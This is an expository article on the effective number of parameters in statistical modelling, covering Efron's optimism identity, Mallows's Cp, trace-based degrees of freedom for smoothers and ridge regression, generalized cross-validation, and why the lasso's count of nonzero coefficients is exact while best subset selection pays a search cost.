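# The effective number of parameters as a measure of model complexity

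## What the effective number of parameters is and why it is defined by sensitivity

The effective number of parameters, also called the effective degrees of freedom, measures how complex a fitted statistical model is. For a linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, it equals the number of coefficients. For other methods it need not be a whole number, and it can be well below the number of coefficients or above it. Statisticians use it mainly to correct a model's misleadingly small error on its training data, and to compare the complexity of methods that have no settings in common. The Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes *Degrees of Freedom* (2014) give the example of kernel regression with a bandwidth of 1.5, an average over the 10 nearest neighbours, and a smoothing spline with a penalty of 0.417. Each method fits a curve to scattered data, but it is impossible to tell from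 the settings which curve is the most flexible.

"Degrees of freedom" is also used in hypothesis testing to identify the reference distribution of a test statistic, such as the t-distribution in a t-test. Wang, Zhao and Fan (2023), in *Degrees of Freedom*, distinguish this sense from the modelling sense, which is the only one of the two that concerns complexity.

The number of coefficients can overstate or understate a model's complexity. Elder (2003), in *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles*, points out that a neural network may not have trained long enough to use all its weights fully, so each weight counts as less than one linear coefficient. In multivariate adaptive regression splines, a method that bends a regression surface at places chosen using the data, each parameter counts as about three. The number of coefficients also doesn't reflect the search for a model. In Elder's example,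 the winning model of a 2001 data-mining competition used only three variables, but the entrants had 140,000 candidate variables and 2,000 cases. With that many candidates, some will look explanatory by luck.

The alternative is to measure how much the prediction at a training point moves when the response at that point is changed slightly and the model is refit. With a rigid fitting procedure the prediction barely moves, while with a flexible one it moves with the response. The effective number of parameters is roughly the sum of these movements over the training points. Flexibility could be measured in many other ways, but this measure has an exact relation to prediction error, which is easiest to see in regression.

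### Training error and two kinds of prediction error

Suppose there are n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each a list of features, and for each input a number yᵢ, the training response. The standard model splits the response into signal and noise:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here f is an unknown function, and the errors εᵢ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and common variance σ². A fitting procedure takes the n pairs and returns a predictor, whose prediction at xᵢ is the fitted value ŷᵢ. The training error is the average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² over the n points.

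Training error usually underestimates the error on new data, because the procedure chose its predictor to lie near the training responses. There are two versions of the error on new data. Fixed-X error is the expected average of (y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² over new responses y*ᵢ = f(xᵢ) + ε*ᵢ at the same inputs, with new noise independent of the old. Random-X error is the expected squared error at a new input drawn from the population together with its response. An agronomist faces fixed-X error if she sows the same plots with the same doses of fertiliser next year, and random-X error if she samples new plots from the same region.

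In *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021), Bradley Efron simulated 20 points around a smooth curve, with noise of variance 2, and fitted a fourth-degree polynomial to them. The training error was 1.99. The error for fresh responses at the same 20 inputs was 2.40, about a fifth higher.

### The shortfall for least squares

For least squares, the average size of this shortfall follows from a short argument. Let the model have p linearly independent features, with p no larger than n. The vector of fitted values is then the projection of the response vector onto the p-dimensional space that the features span. Assume for the moment that the signal lies in this space. The fit reproduces the signal, and it also absorbs whatever part of the noise lies in the same space. Uncorrelated noise has an expected squared length of σ² in each direction, so the fit absorbs pσ² on average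 and leaves (n − p)σ² in the residuals. Dividing by n gives

expected training error = σ²(1 − p/n)

Fresh responses bring noise of their own, worth nσ² in total. The pσ² of old noise that the fit absorbed is now plain error, and because it is independent of the new noise the two amounts add:

expected fixed-X error = σ²(1 + p/n)

The expected prediction error exceeds the expected training error by 2σ²p/n. Half of this difference arises because fitting the noise shrinks the residuals, and the other half because it makes the predictions worse. If the signal lies outside the model space, both errors increase by the same squared bias, so the difference does not change.

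With 100 observations, 10 features and noise of variance 1, the two errors are 0.90 and 1.10. Efron's polynomial has five coefficients, so the average difference in his set-up is 2 × 2 × 5/20 = 1.0, while his one sample showed 0.41. The formula gives the average difference over repeated samples and is a poor predictor of the difference in any one sample. In an experiment with yes-or-no responses, *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) found a correlation of −0.84 between the estimated average difference and the actual difference.

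### Efron's identity

The projection argument is no use for a method that has no p. A more general argument needs only algebra. Write fᵢ for f(xᵢ), add and subtract it inside each squared error, and expand:

(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = (yᵢ − fᵢ)² + (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + 2(yᵢ − fᵢ)(fᵢ − ŷᵢ)

(y*ᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = (y*ᵢ − fᵢ)² + (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + 2(y*ᵢ − fᵢ)(fᵢ − ŷᵢ)

Now take expectations. The first term on the right is σ² in both lines, and the second term is the same quantity in both, so neither contributes to the difference. The cross term for the fresh response has mean zero, because fresh noise is independent of everything that went into the fit. The cross term for the training response does not vanish, since ŷᵢ depends on yᵢ. Its expectation is −2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ). Subtracting the training line from the fresh line and averaging over the n points leaves

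expected fixed-X error − expected training error = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Efron's name for the left-hand side is the optimism. Least squares has optimism 2σ²p/n, so the quantity that plays the part of p for an arbitrary fitting procedure is

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

This is the definition of the effective degrees of freedom, and it turns the identity into optimism = 2σ²df/n. The covariance treats the inputs as fixed and only the noise as random. In *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) interpret the effective degrees of freedom of any predictor as the number of features at which least squares would have the same optimism.

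This definition gives the expected count in simple cases. A prediction fixed before the data are seen has zero covariance with the responses, so it uses no parameters. If the procedure predicts the mean response everywhere, each yᵢ enters the mean with weight 1/n, each covariance is σ²/n, and the total is 1. Least squares on p features gives p. A procedure that returns every training response unchanged has a covariance of σ² at each point, so it has n effective parameters.

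The derivation does not assume normally distributed noise, a correct model or any formula for the fit. University of Michigan's course page *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning* stresses this generality. Efron's 1986 theorem started from yes-or-no responses and covered other measures of error, including the share of wrong predictions. In one example, he used 100 field-goal attempts by a professional football player. A two-parameter logistic regression, which models the probability of success as a function of distance, mispredicted 31 of the kicks, and Efron estimated its optimism at only 0.012. When he fitted the same model to 20 of the kicks, picked at random, it mispredicted 8 and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066. The number of parameters was the same, but each kick had more influence on its own prediction in the smaller sample.

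### Estimating error with a penalty

Rearranged, the identity turns training error into an estimate of fixed-X error:

estimated error = training error + 2σ²df/n

Averaged over the noise, this sum equals the expected fixed-X error exactly. For least squares, with p in place of df, it is Mallows's Cp, which Colin Mallows published in 1973. To choose between models, one computes the sum for each and keeps the model with the smallest. Adding features lowers the training error but raises the penalty, so it reduces the sum only if the error falls by more than the penalty rises. The noise variance is rarely known, so analysts estimate it, for instance from the residuals of a larger model that should have little bias.

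Akaike's information criterion, the corresponding rule for models fitted by maximum likelihood, uses the parameter count as its penalty, though in that setting the count only approximates the summed covariances. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* includes a simulation based on records of 200 transplant patients, using a logistic regression with 17 parameters. The estimated covariance sum averaged 23.08, with a standard error of 0.40.

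Even when the estimate for each candidate is unbiased, the estimate for the selected candidate is biased downward, because the smallest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that noise pushed down. Tibshirani and Rosset, in *Excess Optimism*, study the size of this further bias for predictors tuned by minimising such a sum.

The penalty corrects for prediction error at the training inputs, called fixed-X error. Error at new inputs, called random-X error, is usually larger because new points tend to lie farther from the data. For least squares with n observations and p normally distributed features, Saharon Rosset and Ryan Tibshirani showed that the factor 2 in the penalty must be replaced by 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1) to give random-X error. With 100 observations and 10 features, the factor is 2.12, so the distinction hardly matters, but with 90 features it is 12.1. Patil and colleagues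 expect the two errors to behave alike when the functions are smooth and n is large compared with p, but warn that otherwise they can differ greatly.

A small experiment in Efron's 1986 paper illustrates that Mallows's criterion and cross-validation estimate different kinds of error. In each of 20 trials, Efron fitted a straight line to 20 points and estimated its error both by Mallows's criterion and by cross-validation, which predicts each point from a fit to the others. As an estimate of fixed-X error, Mallows's criterion had a mean squared error of 0.35, compared with 1.60 for cross-validation. For random-X error, cross-validation did better, with 1.47 compared with 1.71 for Mallows's criterion. There were only 20 trials, though, and the uncorrected training error had an even lower mean squared error for fixed-X error, at 0.31. Efron remarks that mean squared error favours estimates with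 a downward bias.

Training and test error can differ for reasons that no covariance captures. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports results from a contest to predict film ratings. Predicting each film's average rating gave a root mean squared error of 1.0104 on the training data and 1.0528 on a held-out set, a gap of about 0.087 in squared error. This predictor is a least-squares fit to about 99 million ratings, with one coefficient for each of 17,770 films. Under Efron's identity, which assumes that new responses have the same distribution as the old ones, its optimism is about 0.0004. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from something else, probably because Netflix built the held-out set from recent ratings and spread them over users far more evenly than in the training data.

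### Three forms of the definition

The covariance is an average over data sets that the analyst does not have. Two other forms of the definition replace it with derivatives, which make the sensitivity explicit, but these forms require stronger assumptions.

Jianming Ye introduced one of them in 1998 under the name generalized degrees of freedom:

df = Σ ∂E[ŷᵢ]/∂fᵢ

Ye measures how fast the expected fitted value for a response changes as that response's mean shifts. Hauenstein, Wood and Dormann, in *Computing AIC for black-box models using generalized degrees of freedom*, quote Ye's description of this as the "sensitivity of each fitted value to perturbations in the corresponding observed value". When the noise is Gaussian, Ye's form equals the covariance form for every fitting procedure with finite variance. The expected fitted value is an integral of ŷᵢ against the normal density of the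 responses, and the mean fᵢ appears only in that density. Differentiating the density with respect to fᵢ multiplies it by (yᵢ − fᵢ)/σ², so the derivative of the integral is E[ŷᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)]/σ², which is Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)/σ². Only the density is differentiated, so the equality holds even if the fitted value jumps as the responses change.

The other derivative form goes back to Charles Stein's work of 1981, and here the derivative does fall on the fit:

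df = E[Σ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ]

Its proof is an integration by parts. Let Z be a standard normal variable with density φ, and let g be a function. The integral of g′φ equals minus the integral of gφ′, and because φ′(z) = −zφ(z), this is E[Z g(Z)]. Hence E[g′(Z)] = E[Z g(Z)], where the right side is the covariance of Z and g(Z). The integration by parts fails if g has jumps. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, gives the exact conditions for many responses. The noise must be Gaussian, and the fitted values must be continuous and "almost differentiable" in the responses, with derivatives of finite expectation. Almost differentiable, also called weakly differentiable, means that along almost every line parallel to a coordinate axis, the fitted value is the integral of its own derivative. Under these conditions, the sum of derivatives at the observed data is an unbiased estimate of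 the effective degrees of freedom. Using this estimate in the penalty gives Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE.

Stein's form can differ from the covariance and Ye's form when the fitted value jumps. Suppose a single response has mean 0 and Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the fitted value is 1 if the response is positive and 0 otherwise. The covariance between the response and the fitted value is 0.40. Ye's form also gives 0.40, because the expected fitted value is the probability of a positive response, which grows at that rate as the mean moves up from 0. Stein's form gives 0, because the fitted value is flat except at the jump. Tibshirani gives an extra term that corrects Stein's formula for many fits with jumps, including some that select variables.

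If the noise is not Gaussian, the three forms can differ even for a smooth fit. Suppose a fitted value is the square of its own response. Ye's form and Stein's both give 2fᵢ for that point, while the covariance form gives 2fᵢ + E[εᵢ³]/σ², where the last term is nonzero if the noise is skewed. Only the covariance form then matches the optimism. All three agree for any noise distribution when each fitted value is a weighted sum of the responses, with weights that do not depend on the responses. The effective number of parameters is then the sum of the weights that the responses have in their own fitted values. Hauenstein and colleagues write Ye's number as Σ ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ, without an expectation. This is correct for such weighted sums, but for a fit that jumps it leads to the same error as in the toy example.

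Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, used "optimism" for the gap between the error on new cases from the population and the error on the training cases, which is a random-X quantity. Three years later he redefined it in the fixed-X framework of Mallows, which he said made the problem easier, and the covariance formula followed. Later papers usually credit the definition of degrees of freedom to Efron and to a 1990 book by Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. By then Grace Wahba had defined an "equivalent degrees of freedom for signal" for smoothing methods. In *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* (2013), she calls it a mistake to have hidden the idea in an earlier paper, and notes that her version depends only on the data, while Efron's is essentially an expected value.

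### Linear in the responses, not in the inputs

The word "linear" causes some confusion in this literature. Tibshirani calls a procedure nonlinear if its fitted values are nonlinear functions of the responses, regardless of the shape of the fitted curve. Efron's fourth-degree polynomial bends as x changes, but the procedure is linear because, with the inputs fixed, each fitted value is a fixed weighted sum of the 20 responses. It has exactly five degrees of freedom. Averaging over nearest neighbours is also linear, though it produces a step function of x. Searching for the best three predictors and then fitting a plane to them gives a function that is linear in the inputs, but the procedure is nonlinear because a change in the responses can change which predictors it picks. A procedure is linear if, at the same inputs, fitting the sum of any two sets of responses gives the sum of their separate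 fitted values, and multiplying the responses by a constant multiplies the fitted values by the same constant.

### A fitted model and a class of models

The two best-known other measures of complexity in machine learning theory describe a whole class of models. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best-matching member of a class can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the data points. Neither depends on the method used to choose a model from the class. Patil and colleagues give the example of a linear model trained by least squares and the same model trained by ridge regression with a strong penalty on large coefficients. The Rademacher complexity is the same for both because the class is the same, but the effective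 degrees of freedom differ.

The effective number of parameters belongs to a fitting procedure applied to a particular problem. It depends on the algorithm and its settings, the inputs, the noise level and, in general, the unknown signal. It can therefore reflect a search for variables or an early stop in training, and the same software can have different effective degrees of freedom on two data sets of equal size. Class-based measures lead to bounds that hold for every model in the class at once, however the analyst chose it. Efron's identity instead gives the exact average gap for one procedure at the training inputs, without a guarantee that covers the whole class.

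Researchers disagree about whether a measure of optimism should be called a measure of complexity. *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013) argues that the two may correspond very poorly, and gives examples in which the degrees of freedom exceed the dimension of the largest model considered.

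## Nearest neighbours and ridge regression: the case where the number is exact

For most fitting procedures, the covariances in Efron's definition depend on the unknown signal, so an analyst can only estimate them. Procedures that are linear in the responses are the exception, because their weights Sᵢⱼ do not depend on the responses:

ŷᵢ = Sᵢ₁y₁ + Sᵢ₂y₂ + … + Sᵢₙyₙ

In matrix form this is ŷ = Sy, where S is the n × n smoother matrix. A predictor of this form is called a linear smoother. *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) describes how to obtain S from any program that fits such a smoother. Given a response vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere, the program outputs the jth column of S.

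The covariance of yᵢ with ŷᵢ is the sum over j of Sᵢⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ). Because the errors are uncorrelated, every term vanishes except the one with j = i, which is Sᵢᵢσ². Summing over the training points and dividing by σ² gives

df = S₁₁ + S₂₂ + … + Sₙₙ = tr(S)

where tr, the trace, stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. The noise variance has cancelled and the signal never enters. An analyst can therefore compute the number exactly, without simulation, before observing a single response. Turning it into the penalty 2σ²df/n still requires a value for σ².

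### Nearest neighbours and other local averages

The k-nearest-neighbours method predicts the response at x by averaging the responses at the k training inputs closest to x. If no two training inputs coincide, the closest input to xᵢ is xᵢ itself, so each response has weight 1/k in its own fitted value. The effective number of parameters is the sum of these n weights, which is n/k. With 100 observations and 5 neighbours it is 20, although the method has no coefficients. Dividing the 100 points into 20 groups of five and predicting each group's mean is a least-squares fit with 20 coefficients, and each response also has weight 1/5 in its own fitted value.

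The effective number of parameters falls as k rises, from n at k = 1, where the method copies every training response, to one at k = n, where it predicts the overall mean. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) acknowledge in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that it may seem counterintuitive for k = 1 to be the most complex setting, and explain it through bias and variance. At a training input, the prediction from a single neighbour has no bias but has the full noise variance σ². Averaging over k neighbours reduces the variance to σ²/k but generally adds some bias.

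A kernel smoother replaces the plain average with a weighted one that gives nearer points more weight. The weight of yⱼ in the prediction at x is K((x − xⱼ)/h) divided by the sum of such terms over all training points, where K is a bump-shaped function and h, the bandwidth, sets its width. A response has a large weight in its own fitted value when few other inputs lie within about a bandwidth of its own input. A smoothing spline is the curve that minimises the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the integral of its squared second derivative. It is also linear in the responses, and its trace falls from n, when λ is close to zero and the curve passes through every point, to 2, when λ is so large that the curve is a straight line.

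Buja and colleagues used degrees of freedom to compare such methods. They fitted several smoothers to 128 values of ozone concentration plotted against an atmospheric pressure gradient, adjusting each to about four degrees of freedom, counted by a variant of the trace explained below. A running mean, which averages the points in a window around each input, needed a window covering 0.27 of the data. A running line, which fits a least-squares line in each window, needed 0.45. For the running mean, the window holds about 35 points, and dividing 128 by 35 gives 3.7 degrees of freedom. Near the two ends the window is cut short, so each response there has a larger weight in its own fitted value, which brings the total to 4.0.

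The trace does not show how unevenly the diagonal weights can be spread. In the ozone example, they were very small except near the ends of the data, where they were largest for the running lines. If an endpoint lies far from the other inputs, its weight in its own running-line fit can approach 1.

For very large n, even computing the diagonal of S can be slow. *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* describes a shortcut that Didier Girard and Mike Hutchinson proposed independently, which is to add independent random numbers δᵢ, with mean zero and variance 1, to the responses and refit. Multiplying each δᵢ by the resulting change in ŷᵢ and summing the products gives an unbiased estimate of tr(S).

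### Ridge regression

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. If X is the n × p matrix of features, its smoother matrix is

S = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The effect of this matrix is simplest along its eigenvectors, a set of perpendicular directions in the space of response vectors. Along the jth direction, S multiplies the response by the factor

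θⱼ = dⱼ²/(dⱼ² + λ)

where dⱼ is the jth singular value of X, a measure of how much the features vary in that direction. The trace of a matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so the effective degrees of freedom are θ₁ + … + θₚ. Without a penalty and with linearly independent features, every factor is 1 and the sum is p. As λ grows the factors shrink towards zero, fastest in the directions where the features vary least.

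If three features have squared singular values of 9, 4 and 1, and λ = 1, the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 2.2 effective parameters. The fit keeps 90 per cent of the response in the direction where the features vary most, but only half in the direction where they vary least.

Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for fitting smooth functions, has the same formula, with the noise variance in place of λ and the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix in place of the dⱼ². *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) calls the sum a natural way to define a dimension for the fit, and notes that S is close to a projection when every eigenvalue is either well above or well below the noise variance. Each factor θⱼ is then near 1 or 0, so the sum is close to the number of directions the fit keeps.

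### Three definitions from three properties of least squares

Buja and colleagues define the effective number of parameters of a linear smoother in three ways, one of which is the trace of S. Each definition is the expression that replaces p when a quantity that depends on p in least squares is calculated for a general S.

The covariance form is tr(S), derived above.

The residual form starts from the residual sum of squares. The residual vector is (I − S)y, and its expected squared length is

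‖(I − S)f‖² + σ²[n − tr(2S − SSᵀ)]

where f is the vector of signal values. The term ‖(I − S)f‖² is squared bias. In least squares the noise contributes σ²(n − p), so tr(2S − SSᵀ) takes the place of p.

The variance form uses the total variance of the fitted values. Since ŷᵢ is a weighted sum of uncorrelated responses, its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights in row i of S. The sum of these variances over all training points is σ²tr(SSᵀ). In least squares the total is pσ², so tr(SSᵀ) takes the place of p.

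For least squares, S is a projection, which means that it is symmetric and that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Then SSᵀ = S and all three forms equal p. In ridge regression S is symmetric but no longer a projection. An eigenvalue θ contributes θ to the covariance form, θ² to the variance form and 2θ − θ² to the residual form, so the three forms separate:

| Form | Definition | Least squares, 3 features | Ridge, eigenvalues 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 |
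|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | tr(2S − SSᵀ) | 3 | 2.7 |
| Covariance | tr(S) | 3 | 2.2 |
| Variance | tr(SSᵀ) | 3 | 1.7 |

The forms fall in the same order for every symmetric smoother whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. Adjacent forms differ by the sum of θ(1 − θ), which is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.5 in the example. Directions that the fit keeps or discards entirely add nothing, while a direction that it shrinks by half adds the most. The forms can also agree when the smoother is not a projection. In k-nearest neighbours, each row of S has k entries of 1/k, whose squares sum to 1/k, so the variance and residual forms are also n/k.

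The covariance form is always the average of the other two, which follows from Efron's identity. Fitting noise lowers the training error by σ²tr(2S − SSᵀ)/n and raises the fixed-X error by σ²tr(SSᵀ)/n. These two effects add up to the optimism, 2σ²tr(S)/n. They are equal in least squares, but ridge regression reduces the second more than the first. With 100 observations and noise variance 1, the ridge fit in the table lowers the training error by 0.027 and raises the fixed-X error by 0.017, for an optimism of 0.044.

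### Which form to use

The penalty that corrects training error for optimism, as in Mallows's Cp, should use tr(S). Using 1.7 or 2.7 instead would give a biased estimate of fixed-X error.

The residual form gives an estimate of the noise variance. In the ridge example with 100 observations, dividing the residual sum of squares by 100 − 2.7 = 97.3 gives an estimate that is too high only by the contribution of the ridge fit's bias. Buja and colleagues also use the residual form to judge whether a more flexible smoother fits better than a simpler one. If the simpler fit is adequate, the residual sum of squares should fall by about σ² for each additional degree of freedom. The usual tests are only approximate here, because the residual sum of squares does not have an exact chi-squared distribution.

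The variance form measures how much noise is in the fitted curve, and Buja and colleagues used it to match their ozone smoothers. They suggest tr(S) for an analyst who wants a single number, because it is the easiest to compute. SAS's *The LOESS Procedure*, the documentation for a local regression program, lists all three forms but gives the name "Equivalent Number of Parameters" to the variance form instead. Two programs can therefore report different numbers of parameters for the same curve.

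Only the variance form extends to inputs outside the training set, because a new input has no training response from which to compute a covariance with the prediction or a residual. The prediction at a new input x is still a weighted sum of the training responses, with weight vector s(x), and for fixed weights its variance is σ²‖s(x)‖². Curth and colleagues therefore define the effective number of parameters over any set of inputs as n times the average of ‖s(x)‖². For nearest neighbours this is n/k at new inputs too, because each prediction is still an average of k responses. For any average with nonnegative weights that sum to one, the effective number of parameters lies between 1, when all responses count equally, and n, when each prediction copies a single response. Dividing n by the effective number of parameters gives an effective number of neighbours. For other smoothers, the number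 at new inputs can differ from the number at the training inputs.

### Choosing the amount of smoothing

The trace is known once λ, k or h is fixed, but someone has to choose that setting. Training error is no guide, since it favours the most flexible fit, and Mallows's criterion needs an estimate of σ². Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each response from a fit to the others, needs none. For ridge regression and smoothing splines it does not require n separate fits, because the error in predicting the omitted response is

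(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/(1 − Sᵢᵢ)

A response with a large weight in its own fitted value has a misleadingly small residual, and the division corrects for this.

Generalized cross-validation, or GCV, replaces each Sᵢᵢ in this formula with the average of the diagonal, tr(S)/n:

GCV = training error / (1 − tr(S)/n)²

The analyst computes this score for a range of settings and keeps the setting with the lowest score. *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions* (Craven and Wahba, 1979) used the score for splines, and *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter* (Golub, Heath and Wahba, 1979) used it for ridge regression.

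Averaging the diagonal, as GCV does, fixes a weakness of leave-one-out. With Gaussian noise, rotating the response vector and the columns of X together leaves the information in the data unchanged, yet leave-one-out can then select a different λ. Golub and colleagues give an extreme case in which each coefficient affects only one response. Once that response is left out, the remaining data contain no information about its coefficient, so ridge regression predicts zero for every λ and the leave-one-out score is constant. GCV does not change under rotation, and in this case it generally still varies with λ.

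Golub and colleagues also ran a simulation with 21 observations and 10 nearly collinear features. In the four runs with the least noise, the penalties chosen by GCV gave a mean squared error at the training inputs of at most 1.10 times the lowest achievable. Those chosen by leave-one-out gave at least 48,000 times the lowest. A version of Mallows's criterion did about as well as GCV. The simulation used one design and one set of coefficients, and Golub and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

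When u = tr(S)/n is small, GCV is close to Mallows's criterion. Since 1/(1 − u)² is then about 1 + 2u, the score is roughly the training error plus 2u times the training error. The second term is Mallows's penalty with the training error in place of σ². Efron made this connection in 1986, as *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (2019) notes. Golub and colleagues proved that the relative discrepancy between the expected score, less σ², and the expected squared error in estimating the signal at the training inputs is at most (2u + u²/v)/(1 − u)², where v = tr(S²)/n. For the ridge example with 100 observations, this bound is about 8 per cent. Li's *From Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimates to the Method of Generalized Cross Validation* later gave consistency results for GCV in nearest neighbours, ridge regression and smoothing splines.

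When tr(S) is a large fraction of n, GCV behaves more like an estimate of random-X error than of fixed-X error. Consider least squares with 100 observations, noise variance 1, normally distributed features and a signal that the model can represent. The expected GCV score is 1/(1 − p/n) for p features. With 10 features it is 1.11, the fixed-X error is 1.10 and the random-X error is 1.11. With 90 features the score is 10, the fixed-X error is 1.9 and the random-X error is 11. The score is then much closer to the error at new inputs, even though it is calculated entirely at the training inputs.

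Recent theory confirms this for ridge regression with many features. In *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, Shinkyu (2026) lets n and p grow in a fixed ratio, which may exceed 1, and proves that the GCV score converges to the random-X error of the fitted model over a range of penalties that includes zero and some negative values. An earlier proof of this kind, in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), assumed a linear signal. Patil and co-authors extended the result to nonlinear signals in 2022, under a stricter limit on how extreme the responses can be. Shinkyu relaxes that limit but requires departures from linearity to vanish as the sample grows. With more features than observations and no penalty, the residuals are zero and tr(S) = n, so the GCV formula gives 0/0, and one uses its limit as λ approaches zero.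 In simulations with 100 observations and between 10 and 4,000 features, ridge regression predicted about as well with the penalty chosen by GCV as with the best penalty in hindsight.

Choosing λ in this way also affects the degrees of freedom. Wang and colleagues show that a linear smoother has no search cost, because S is fixed in advance. When λ depends on the responses, so does S, and Sᵢⱼ can no longer be taken outside the covariance as a constant. Buja and colleagues therefore class a smoother tuned by cross-validation as nonlinear. The trace at the selected λ is exact only if the analyst would have used that λ whatever the responses had been, and it leaves out any contribution from the selection.

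## The lasso and best subset selection: what searching for variables costs

Variable selection depends on the responses even more strongly than tuning a smoother does, because a small change in the responses can replace one set of selected features with another. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007) begin *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* with a simple procedure that searches p features for the one most strongly correlated with the responses, then fits a line to that feature by least squares. The final model has one slope, but its effective degrees of freedom exceed one because the choice of feature also depends on the noise.

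Some procedures search without paying this price. Let X be the matrix of features and β the vector of coefficients. Best subset selection chooses β to minimise

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ × (number of nonzero coefficients)

and the lasso chooses it to minimise

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

The lasso and best subset selection both select variables by setting some coefficients to exactly zero. Best subset selection fits the remaining coefficients by ordinary least squares, while the lasso also shrinks them towards zero. Tibshirani compared the two in a simulation with 20 observations and 10 correlated features, drawing 100 sets of responses and estimating the degrees of freedom from the covariances. The lasso's degrees of freedom closely matched its average number of nonzero coefficients. Best subset selection had about nine degrees of freedom when it kept slightly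 fewer than three coefficients on average.

### Soft and hard thresholding

The reason is easiest to see with orthonormal features, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The least-squares coefficient of feature j, zⱼ, equals a fixed mean μⱼ plus noise of variance σ², and the noise is uncorrelated across features. Up to a constant, ½‖y − Xβ‖² is then the sum of ½(zⱼ − βⱼ)² over the features, so both procedures treat each coefficient separately. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of Cov(zⱼ, β̂ⱼ) over the features, divided by σ², where β̂ⱼ is the coefficient that the procedure fits.

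In best subset selection, dropping feature j costs ½zⱼ² and keeping it costs λ. The procedure therefore keeps zⱼ, unchanged, if |zⱼ| exceeds the threshold t = √(2λ). This is hard thresholding. The lasso minimises ½(zⱼ − βⱼ)² + λ|βⱼ|, which moves zⱼ towards zero by λ and stops at zero if it gets there. This is soft thresholding, with t = λ:

hard: β̂ⱼ = zⱼ if |zⱼ| > t, and 0 otherwise

soft: β̂ⱼ = zⱼ − t·sign(zⱼ) if |zⱼ| > t, and 0 otherwise

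Suppose there are 100 observations, 100 orthonormal features, Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and no signal. Setting λ = 2 gives both rules a threshold of 2. A standard normal variable lies more than 2 from zero with probability 0.0455, so each rule keeps about 4.6 coefficients on average.

Without a signal, each covariance is the average of zⱼβ̂ⱼ. Under hard thresholding, this product is zⱼ² for a kept coefficient. The kept coefficients all exceed 2 in absolute value and their squares average 5.75, so the 4.55 kept coefficients contribute 26.1 effective degrees of freedom. Under soft thresholding, the product is zⱼ² − 2|zⱼ|. The subtracted term averages 4.75, so each kept coefficient contributes exactly 1 on average, for a total of 4.55.

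| | Soft thresholding (lasso) | Hard thresholding (best subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of coefficients kept | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Effective degrees of freedom | 4.6 | 26.1 |
| Expected training error | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Expected fixed-X error | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| Optimism | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Using the number of kept coefficients in Mallows's penalty gives an estimated error of 0.74 + 0.09 = 0.83 for the hard-thresholded fit. This is too low, because no predictor can have an expected error below the noise variance of 1.

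### Why the count is exact for the lasso

Stein's form of the definition explains why each kept coefficient counts as exactly one in soft thresholding. As zⱼ grows, the fitted coefficient stays at zero until zⱼ reaches the threshold, then rises from zero with slope 1. There is no jump, so Stein's formula applies when the noise is Gaussian. The derivative is 1 for a kept coefficient and 0 for the others, and the sum of the derivatives is the number of coefficients kept. Taking the expectation gives

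df = E[number of nonzero coefficients]

for any signal, as long as λ is fixed in advance.

With correlated features, the lasso no longer treats each coefficient separately, but the argument still works. Let A be the set of selected features, X_A the matrix of those features and s the vector of signs of their coefficients. If the selected features are linearly independent, the fitted values are

ŷ = P_A y − λX_A(X_AᵀX_A)⁻¹s

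where P_A is the projection onto the space that the selected features span. The second term is the shrinkage. A small change in the responses almost always leaves A and s as they were, so the second term has derivative zero. Only the projection contributes, and its trace is the number of selected features.

The last step is to show that the fit does not jump when A changes. Tibshirani and Taylor (2011) prove this geometrically in *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems*. The lasso's fitted values equal y minus its projection onto a convex polyhedron, the set of vectors whose inner product with every feature is at most λ in absolute value. Subtracting a projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points. So when the responses move by some distance, the fitted values move by at most that distance and cannot jump.

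Zou and colleagues proved the result for linearly independent features. Tibshirani and Taylor extended it to any set of features, including sets with more features than observations. Without linear independence, the lasso can have several solutions that select different features but give the same fitted values. The degrees of freedom are the expected number of linearly independent features among those selected. With probability one, all the solutions have the same number of linearly independent selected features.

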